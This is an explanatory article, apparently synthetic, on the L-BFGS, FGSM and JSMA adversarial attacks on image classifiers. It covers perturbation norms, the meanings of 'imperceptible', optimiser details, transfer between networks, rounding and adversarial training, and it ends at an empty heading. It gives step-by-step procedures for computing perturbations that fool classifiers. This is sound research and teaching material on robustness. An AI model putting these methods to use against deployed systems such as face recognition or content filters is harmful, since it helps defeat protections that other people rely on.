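# The L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA attacks: why they were called imperceptible, and how far they can be detected

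## Adversarial images and three meanings of "imperceptible"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. In an image, this means changing pixel values. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers published three methods for computing these changes: the L-BFGS attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Later work on defending neural networks used all three as standard tests and often described their changes as imperceptible. That word has covered several claims that each need their own evidence, and the papers behind those claims measure the changes in different units.

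### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, usually between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier returns one label from a fixed set. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write the classifier as a function from ℝⁿ to {1, 2, …, k}, where n is the number of pixel values and k the number of labels.

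A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability.

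Training sets the weights. A cost function J is large when the network puts little probability on the correct label, and the training program adjusts the weights step by step to bring J down. To do so it needs the gradient of J, the rate at which J changes with each weight. An algorithm called back-propagation computes these rates by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. Carried one step further, to the pixels themselves, the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input:

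∇ₓJ = (∂J/∂x₁, ∂J/∂x₂, …, ∂J/∂xₙ)

Here the weights stay fixed and the image varies. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 3 means raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and an entry near zero means small changes to that value hardly affect the loss. These estimates are accurate only near the image for which the program computed the gradient. In a deep network, the gradient of the score differs from one image to the next. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient would be the list of weights, the same for every image.

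### The discovery of 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that small, carefully computed changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), the group wanted to understand what networks had learned, not to attack them, and so looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the object itself to look different, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper.

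Attacks on classifiers began earlier, and Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 but was posted later, extended such evasion to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient. Its main target was a filter for malicious PDF files, but it also altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier took it for a 7. The altered digit looked only weakly like a 7, and a variant that pulled it towards real 7s produced something between the two digits. The paper's limit on changes represented the attacker's effort and did not take into account whether a person could see them.

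### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the label of the original image x as C(x) = l. An untargeted attack then looks for a nearby image x′ with C(x′) ≠ l, and a targeted attack looks for one with C(x′) = t, where t is a chosen label other than l. Targeted attacks are harder, but sometimes only a targeted attack is useful. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building, who gains nothing if the face recognition system mistakes them for another stranger. The older security literature used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample, so Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted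 ones.

All three attacks need gradients, and computing them requires the network's weights. Researchers call this the white-box setting. The assumption is generous to the attacker, since owners of deployed systems rarely publish their weights, but Biggio and Roli defend it as a worst case that bounds how much damage an attack could do. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute network on similar data and attack that instead, and many of the resulting images will fool the real target too. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights may still not know about a detector, a separate test that labels inputs as clean or adversarial.

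### Invisible, label-preserving, undetectable

Szegedy and colleagues call their changes "hardly perceptible" in the abstract, "imperceptible" in the introduction, and "visually hard to distinguish" in the results. In its official terminology for attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) still describes adversarial examples as often imperceptible to humans.

"Imperceptible" can mean three things here. A change is invisible if a viewer sees no difference between the altered image and the original. It is label-preserving if a viewer still names the right object. It is undetectable if no test can tell altered images from clean ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, similarly distinguish "indistinguishable" from "content-preserving" changes. They like the word "indistinguishable" because it makes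 the comparison with the original explicit. A viewer who never sees the original may miss a change that would be obvious side by side.

If a change is invisible, it also preserves the label, at least for viewers who named the original correctly, because a viewer who sees no difference will give both images the same name. The other inferences between these claims fail, as small examples show.

A few dozen grey specks scattered over a handwritten 3 are plainly visible, but people still read a 3. The change preserves the label, and a program that counts isolated dots would easily find it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rely on this kind of case for digit images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argue that a pixel in those images amounts to ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people read the altered digits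 without difficulty. This supports label preservation but not invisibility, since 0.25 in either direction is a quarter of the whole range from black to white.

Next, suppose a scanned digit has a blank background of exactly 0 on the usual 0-to-255 scale of an image file, and we raise every background pixel to 1. This change of one grey level is the smallest the file can store, and no viewer will notice it. But a program that reads the file can easily detect it, because a background that should be all zeros now contains none.

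An example of the last case is replacing a scanned 4 with a scanned 9 that resembles it. A viewer sees the change and reads a different digit, but no test of the new image alone can detect the replacement, because the 9 is an ordinary clean scan.

"Undetectable" also differs from the other two because it is a claim about every test that anyone might devise. One working test refutes it, but no number of failed tests can prove it.

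Which claim matters depends on the argument. Szegedy and colleagues expected a network to keep its answer under a small change because a small change cannot turn one object into another. That argument requires only that the label stay correct, though invisibility makes the failure more striking. Goodfellow goes further and calls it a "common misconception" that researchers keep changes small to make them imperceptible. He says they keep them small so that the original image's label still applies and they don't have to pay a person to look at the altered one, and that they would happily test larger changes if they could label the results.

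Security scenarios also differ in whether the attacker needs an imperceptible change. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping and thick borders as long as they can follow the fight, so this attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. An attacker would need to hide them from a suspicious person who can compare the images with the originals.

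### The image sets

Most of the numbers in this literature come from three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet consists of much larger photographs, and the version most of these experiments use has 1,000 classes, some of them obscure. Goodfellow mentions the dhole, an Asian wild dog that few people could name. If a viewer mislabels a perturbed image from such a class, that is not evidence of the perturbation's effect, because the viewer may not know the class.

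### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, pixel by pixel. Write its entries as d₁ to dₙ. Four numbers describe its size:

- The L0 size is the number of pixels changed.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²).
- The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, max |dᵢ|.
- The root mean square (RMS) distortion is √((d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n), which equals the L2 size divided by √n. Szegedy and colleagues report this figure, with n = 784 for MNIST.

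Suppose every pixel of a 28×28 image changes by 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L0 size is 784, the number of pixels changed. The L2 size is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, the L∞ size is 0.1, and the RMS distortion is 2.8/28 = 0.1. Suppose instead that only ten pixels change, each by 1, from blank to full ink. The L0 size is then 10, the L2 size is √10 ≈ 3.16, the L∞ size is 1, and the RMS distortion is 3.16/28 ≈ 0.113.

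Goodfellow gives two more changes for comparison. He searched MNIST for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L2 size was a 4 and a 9. He also added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4, which was still readable as a 4. The RMS figures for both changes come from dividing his L2 sizes by 28.

| Change to a 28×28 image | L0 | L2 | L∞ | RMS |
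|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten pixels move by 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.113 |
| A 4 becomes the nearest 9 | 110 | 2.83 | 1 | 0.101 |
| Random noise up to 0.3 on a 4 | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.171 |

The first three changes have nearly the same L2 size and RMS distortion, but a viewer would see a faint haze in the first, ten stray dots in the second and a different digit in the third. The noisy 4 has a larger L2 size than the change from 4 to 9, even though only the noisy 4 keeps its label. The L∞ size distinguishes these two changes better, because the noise measures 0.3 and even the closest pair of digits by that measure is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow explains that a cap on the L∞ size stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels and so erasing or drawing a stroke. He concedes that the example of uniform noise favors L∞, and that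 the L0 size can work better in other examples.

The L2 size also grows with the image. Dividing by √n removes this effect, where √n is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values) and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. If every value moves by one grey level, the L2 size is 0.11 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on the photograph, while the L∞ size and the RMS distortion are 0.0039 in all three. For colour images, the L0 size depends on whether pixels or values are counted. Serban and colleagues count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, and a count of values could be up to three times higher.

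Papers scale pixels differently, so the sizes of the changes they report can't always be compared directly. An 8-bit image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one grey level is a step of 1/255 of that range. Researchers usually rescale these values before giving them to a network. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Biggio and colleagues allowed their attack on an image of a 3 a total change of 5,000 grey levels, which is 19.6 after division by 255. Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 as the size of one grey level after GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, has converted the pixels to its own scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels. For CIFAR-10, they used preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a change of 0.1 in those pixels can't be converted to grey levels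 without the details of the preprocessing.

Even a correctly converted size does not measure visibility. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people do not notice when a whole image moves up by one pixel, but do notice faint noise on a smooth surface. The L2 size of such a shift can be very large. Moving a sharp vertical stroke 20 pixels tall one column to the side blanks 20 pixels and fills 20 others with ink, which gives an L2 size of √40 ≈ 6.3, more than twice the distance between the 4 and the 9. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes the mismatch partly to these norms giving every pixel equal weight, although the pixels that form edges matter more to a viewer.

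Researchers have mostly used the norms anyway. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured their changes with these norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

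## The L-BFGS attack: searching for the smallest change

The L-BFGS attack looks for the nearest image to which a network gives a chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues write x for an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier and l for the label they want. The perturbation r should then solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation. The condition on the label makes the attack targeted. The condition on the pixels, called a box constraint, keeps every value between black and white, so the result is still an image. Several perturbations may tie for the smallest, and any of them is a valid solution.

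A program can't solve this problem by following gradients, because the label has no useful gradient. As the pixels move, f(x + r) stays at one label and then jumps to another, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the condition on the label and added a penalty for missing it:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target label l. It is 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. Training uses the same loss, but with the correct label instead of the target label.

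Cross-entropy loss can be above zero even when the classifier gives the image the target label. With ten classes, for example, the target can be the most probable class with a probability of 0.4, where the loss is 0.92. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, explain the penalty by claiming that the loss is zero exactly when the image has the target label, which is not true of cross-entropy. The attacker has to run the classifier on each result to see whether the attack has worked.

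### Which value of c?

The constant c weights the size of the change relative to the loss. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c > 0 at which the solution has the label l. In their formula, however, c multiplies the size of the change, so a larger c favours a smaller change.

A small example shows which value of c is needed. Suppose a classifier has two labels and an image can move in only one direction. The target's logit starts 4 below the other label's, and each unit of distance closes the gap by 2, so the label changes at a distance of 2. The loss at distance r is ln(1 + e^(4−2r)). The attack minimizes c·r plus this loss. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives c = 2/(1 + e^(2r−4)), which can be solved for the chosen distance at each c.

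| c | Distance moved | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.65 | target |
| 0.1 | 3.47 | target |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | target |
| 1 | 2.00 | on the boundary |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | original |
| 2 | 0 | original |

Every c below 1 succeeds, so no smallest c works, and very small values give needlessly large changes. The best choice is the largest c that still succeeds, just under 1. Dividing the objective by c gives |r| + C·loss with C = 1/c, where the best choice is the smallest C that succeeds. The sentence in the 2013 paper fits this second form. The paper reports small distortions, which suggests that the program searched in the right direction and that only the wording is wrong.

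Later papers restate the attack in different ways. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) multiply the squared distance by c and describe searching for the c that gives the nearest adversarial example. In their own attack, they multiply the loss by c instead and usually take the smallest value that works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also multiplies the squared distance by c, but doesn't specify whether the search should raise or lower it. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) multiply the distance by c and describe trying larger and larger values until one succeeds, although raising c in that formula makes success less likely. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the L∞ norm where the original has the L2 norm, so it describes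 a different attack.

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) describes the search most clearly. The goal is to find the lowest C at which the attack succeeds. Tabacof and Valle note that C = 0 always fails because the distortion then shrinks to nothing, so C must multiply the loss. Their program starts with a tiny C and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the highest failing value and the lowest successful one, replaces one of the two according to the result, and repeats until the two values are nearly equal. Each trial is a complete optimisation that starts from the best perturbation found so far to save time.

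### How the optimiser moves

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four mathematicians behind the parent method. It is a general tool for minimising smooth functions, and Szegedy and colleagues also trained their MNIST networks with it. For a fixed c, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Run the network forwards on the current image to compute the objective, and backwards to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.
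2. Combine the gradient with a record of recent steps to choose a direction.
3. Try a step in that direction, and adjust its length until the objective falls far enough. This is a line search, separate from the search over c.
4. Hold any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 and would go further, and let the others move.
5. Store the step and the resulting change in the gradient, discard the oldest entry if the record is full, and start again.

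L-BFGS uses the record to estimate curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose there is only one pixel, and the gradient is −10 at the start and −6 after a step of 1. The gradient rose by 4 over one unit, so at that rate it would reach zero after another 1.5 units. Plain gradient descent has no such estimate, so someone has to choose the step size.

The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of input values. Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network whose input has 221 × 221 × 3 = 146,523 values, so the full matrix would have about 21 billion entries. Instead of building it, L-BFGS computes its search direction from past steps and the matching changes in the gradient. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 of each, about 4.4 million numbers in total. The full BFGS method stores a whole matrix and estimates curvature more accurately. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) makes the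 full method practical by choosing a limited set of pixels at the start and changing only those.

L-BFGS-B is the version of the optimiser with step 4 built in. Carlini and Wagner explain why clipping the pixels after each step can be a poor substitute. An optimiser that relies on its past steps calculates each new step from the point it has just computed, and clipping moves that point without updating the optimiser's record.

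### Why the attack is slow and only nearly minimal

One run of the optimiser takes many passes through the network, and the search over c takes many runs. Tabacof and Valle allowed 150 iterations per run, so ten values of c could need 1,500 gradient computations for a single image. Finding the easiest wrong label would multiply this by the number of labels. They judged that to be too much computation for ImageNet, so they picked target labels at random.

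Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compared the L-BFGS attack's running time on a laptop with that of their own method. Their method repeatedly treats the network as linear near the current image and steps to the nearest boundary. They measured each change by dividing its L2 norm by the L2 norm of the image.

| Network | L-BFGS time | DeepFool time | L-BFGS size | DeepFool size |
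|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | over 4 s | 0.11 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | over 2 s | 0.05 s | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | over 50 s | 1.1 s | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | over 7 s | 0.22 s | 0.039 | 0.030 |

L-BFGS took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool on every network with figures for both, and its changes were between 4% and 30% larger. Some of the difference in size may be because DeepFool has an easier task, since it accepts whichever wrong label is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no L-BFGS figures for the two ImageNet networks they tested, and write that the method does not scale to large datasets.

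The attack can miss the smallest change because the loss of a deep network is not convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest value, so an optimiser that goes downhill can't get stuck at a worse one. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for neural networks, where the optimiser may stop at a local minimum far from the best one. Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem isn't convex even for a linear classifier. The images that keep their original label form a convex region, and the attacker needs the nearest point outside it, which could lie across any of several boundaries.

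The choice of loss adds to the error. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST with a different optimiser and random target labels. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but the changes it produced had an average L2 size of 4.35, against 3.47 for the objective they preferred. They also found that when the loss has a large weight, the optimiser's first steps follow whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance, which leads to a poorer solution.

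These errors can only lead to overestimates of the smallest successful perturbation, because any perturbation that succeeds is at least that large. The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits.

### How large the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues tested six classifiers on MNIST. Three were linear and differed in weight decay λ, a training penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the sixth was built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. For each classifier, they measured the average RMS distortion needed to reduce training-set accuracy to zero. The last column shows this distortion multiplied by 255.

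| Classifier | Test error | RMS distortion | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.8 |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻² | 9.4% | 0.10 | 25.5 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 35.7 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 14.8 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 16.6 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 21.9 |

These changes are not tiny, since the largest average, 0.14, is about a seventh of the full range from black to white. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives an average of 0.084 for another network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The paper's formula lacks the square root. Taken literally, it would imply an RMS of 0.29, so 0.084 is probably the RMS itself.

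The average distortion was between 9 and 21 times smaller for photographs than for the MNIST digits. Over 64 examples for AlexNet, an ImageNet network, it was 0.006508, or about 1.7 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the paper's figure an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues magnified the differences tenfold to display them. "Imperceptible" is therefore much easier to defend for the photographs than for the digits, though only viewers could settle whether it is accurate.

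Tabacof and Valle found a similar gap with 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. The standard deviation of the change was 18.3 grey levels for a linear classifier on MNIST, 23.0 for a convolutional network on MNIST, and 1.9 for OverFeat. A standard deviation equals the RMS distortion only when the average change is zero, and they report an average of 118 for OverFeat. The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals, so this average is probably an offset left over from preprocessing. They also found that the changes had heavier tails than a bell curve, so a few values moved much further than the standard deviation suggests.

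### Why random noise does so much less

Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, the digits were "hardly readable", yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits printed beside them correctly, although their distortions were about 0.06.

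Smaller noise caused few errors. At a standard deviation of 0.1, both networks with two hidden layers still classified all their training images correctly. At 0.3, five times the distortion of their adversarial examples, they got 5% and 4.3% wrong.

Geometry explains most of this. An RMS distortion of 0.058 on a 28×28 image is an L2 size of 1.62, and the attack directs all of it toward crossing a boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a larger L2 size, about 2.8, but it is spread over 784 directions and typically moves the image by only 0.1 in any one of them. If the nearest boundary were flat and 1.62 away, this noise would have to move the image 16 standard deviations toward it to cross. With a standard deviation of 1, crossing would take only 1.6 standard deviations, which is fairly common. This account is rough, because real boundaries curve and some images lie closer to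 them. It also implies that a network's resistance to random noise is weak evidence of its resistance to deliberate changes.

Tests with random noise also show that adversarial images occupy regions of space, rather than isolated points that a slight disturbance would destroy. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the images form extremely improbable pockets that nonetheless lie close to almost every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tabacof and Valle added noise to each adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level. The adversarial images did not all lose their wrong labels until the noise was considerably stronger than the perturbation that had produced them, especially on ImageNet. The originals were even more stable.

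### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then gave the images made for each MNIST classifier to the other five. The rows below show which classifier the images were made for, and the columns show which classifier was tested on them. The entries are error rates, and the last row is for unaltered training images.

| Made for | Linear 10⁻⁴ | Linear 10⁻² | Linear 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
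|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear 10⁻² | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

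The paper describes the share that transfers as relatively large, but the last row shows that the linear classifier with λ = 1 already gets 21.2% of clean images wrong, so an error of 22.7% or 21.1% is hardly any transfer. The highest rates come from images made for the two linear classifiers that needed the largest distortions. Between the two networks with hidden layers, which made no errors on clean training images, 6.6% of the images transferred one way and 20.3% the other. Larger noise caused no errors in either network, so the adversarial images do transfer, but only modestly.

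They also tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other. The networks had error rates of 2% to 2.1% on clean test images. Adversarial examples made from the test set for the first two networks caused error rates of 5.9% and 5.1% in the third, and those made for the third caused an error rate of 8.2% in each of the first two.

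Stretching the perturbations to an RMS of 0.1 raised error rates to between 22% and 50% between networks trained on different halves of the data, and to 96% and 98% between the two networks trained on the same half. Gaussian noise of the same strength left error rates below 3%. The printed formula for the stretching divides the perturbation by its L2 norm and multiplies by 0.1, which would shrink it to an RMS of 0.0036. It gives the stated 0.1 only if the divisor is the RMS distortion.

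The smallest perturbation that fools one network stops just past that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie a little further on. An attacker without the target's weights would therefore do better to use a perturbation larger than the minimum.

### Layer-by-layer limits on sensitivity

To explain how small changes could have such effects, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. A layer φₖ has a Lipschitz constant Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r,

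‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

A constant of 3 means that the output never moves more than three times as far as the input. For a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, serves as Lₖ. Replacing negatives with zero can't increase the distance between two outputs, so it doesn't raise this limit. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, they calculated the value with a Fourier transform.

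The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplied together, they allow a change in the input to be magnified at most about 793,000 times, excluding the effect of the normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues observe that instability can appear as early as the first layer, whose bound is above 1.

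Large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may never reach their limits on the same input. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product of the bounds is 100. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so their true magnification is 1. Even a large change in the output may not change the label, for example if all the logits rise by the same amount.

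A small bound guarantees that sufficiently small changes cannot alter the label. If the top logit leads the runner-up by M and the whole network has the bound L, no change with an L2 size below M/(√2·L) can alter the label. For AlexNet with a lead of 10, this guarantees the label only for changes up to a size of about 0.000009. Moving one pixel value by one grey level is a change of 0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the guarantee covers no change that an image file could store. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the bounds during training to make them smaller.

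### What rounding does to the smallest changes

The optimiser treats pixel values as real numbers, but saving an adversarial image as an 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest grey level. Any change smaller than half a level disappears. This hardly matters for MNIST, where typical changes are 15 grey levels or more. On AlexNet the average distortion was 1.7 levels. If these changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them would be lost to rounding. The share is probably higher with the heavier tails that Tabacof and Valle found, because for the same standard deviation, a distribution with a few large changes also has more small ones.

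The rounding error is small, about 0.3 grey levels RMS, but it can still undo the attack because the search over c is designed to stop close to the boundary.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how often rounding makes an attack fail. Their L-BFGS attack on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, succeeded on all 100 photographs before rounding and on 77% afterwards. In the same study, FGSM and JSMA succeeded almost as often after rounding as before, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for even smaller changes, fell from 100% to 10%. Bu and colleagues conclude that L-BFGS users can't prevent these failures by adjusting the attack's settings, because the optimiser offers no control over how much each pixel changes.

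Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to degrade their images only slightly. When it made an attack fail, they could repair the image by changing one pixel at a time to another whole-number value, and they report that this never failed for their attacks. Bu and colleagues found a much worse result, partly because they counted the images that still fooled the network after conversion with each tool's own routine. An attacker using L-BFGS could make a similar repair, or choose a slightly larger perturbation that leaves room for rounding.

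## The fast gradient sign method: one step on every pixel

The L-BFGS attack can take more than a thousand gradient computations for a single image, while the fast gradient sign method takes one. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist, which is that networks behave too much like weighted sums of their inputs. For a weighted sum, a few lines of algebra give the most damaging small change.

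### The best change to a weighted sum

Suppose a classifier's score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where x is the image and w the list of weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by

w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ

The attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε, which caps the L∞ size of the change. Each pixel contributes its own term, so the attacker can choose every ηᵢ separately. The most that pixel i can add is ε|wᵢ|, and it adds that much by moving up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

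η = ε·sign(w)

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or, if the weight is zero, 0. The score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight.

An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.05 and ε is 0.25, the score rises by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If each pixel instead moved by 0.25 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel. The score would typically change by about 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35, because the sum of 784 random signs has a standard deviation of √784 = 28.

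The change in the score grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size stays at ε. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values and weights of the same size, a change of one grey level per value would move the score by 29.5. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model picks up whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals are much stronger.

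"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies the L∞ limit by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than one grey level, so a classifier shouldn't react to smaller changes. The paper's MNIST experiments use an ε of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, so this argument doesn't cover them. The experiments rely on the separate claim that people can still read the digits.

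The method is exact for logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits altered with ε = 0.25. The pattern of signs that caused these errors looked unrelated to 3s or 7s to a person.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network's loss J is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but near a given image a weighted sum approximates it:

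J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ(x)

The gradient now takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attack is untargeted, since it only tries to raise the loss on the correct label. It has four steps:

1. Run the network forwards on the image and compute the loss for the correct label.
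2. Run back-propagation to get the gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Take the sign of each entry, multiply it by ε and add the result to the image.
4. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

Suppose three pixels have values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.98 on a 0-to-1 scale, with gradient entries of 3, −0.2 and 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the step changes the values to 0.6, −0.05 and 1.08, and clipping then gives 0.6, 0 and 1.

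The 2014 formula does not include clipping. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a clipping rule for a repeated version of the attack. The rule keeps every value between 0 and 255 and within ε of the original. A single step can't exceed ε, so only the limits of 0 and 255 matter for FGSM. They matter a good deal on MNIST, where most of a digit's background is exactly 0. After clipping, a background pixel at 0 rises to ε if its gradient sign is positive and stays at 0 if the sign is negative.

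To make the network output a chosen label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues often choose the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

Speed mattered most for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. The network's weights keep changing, so the training program has to keep making new attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) notes that the computation grows with the number of attack steps, because each step needs a full round of back-propagation. L-BFGS had been too slow for adversarial training to be explored properly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight in the training loss. The error of their MNIST network on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782%. On FGSM digits the error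 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random changes of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 91%. The protection did not extend to stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), training with single steps towards the least likely label raised an ImageNet network's accuracy against that attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16 grey levels, but accuracy was only 1.5% when the attack repeated its step.

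### Error rates and their settings

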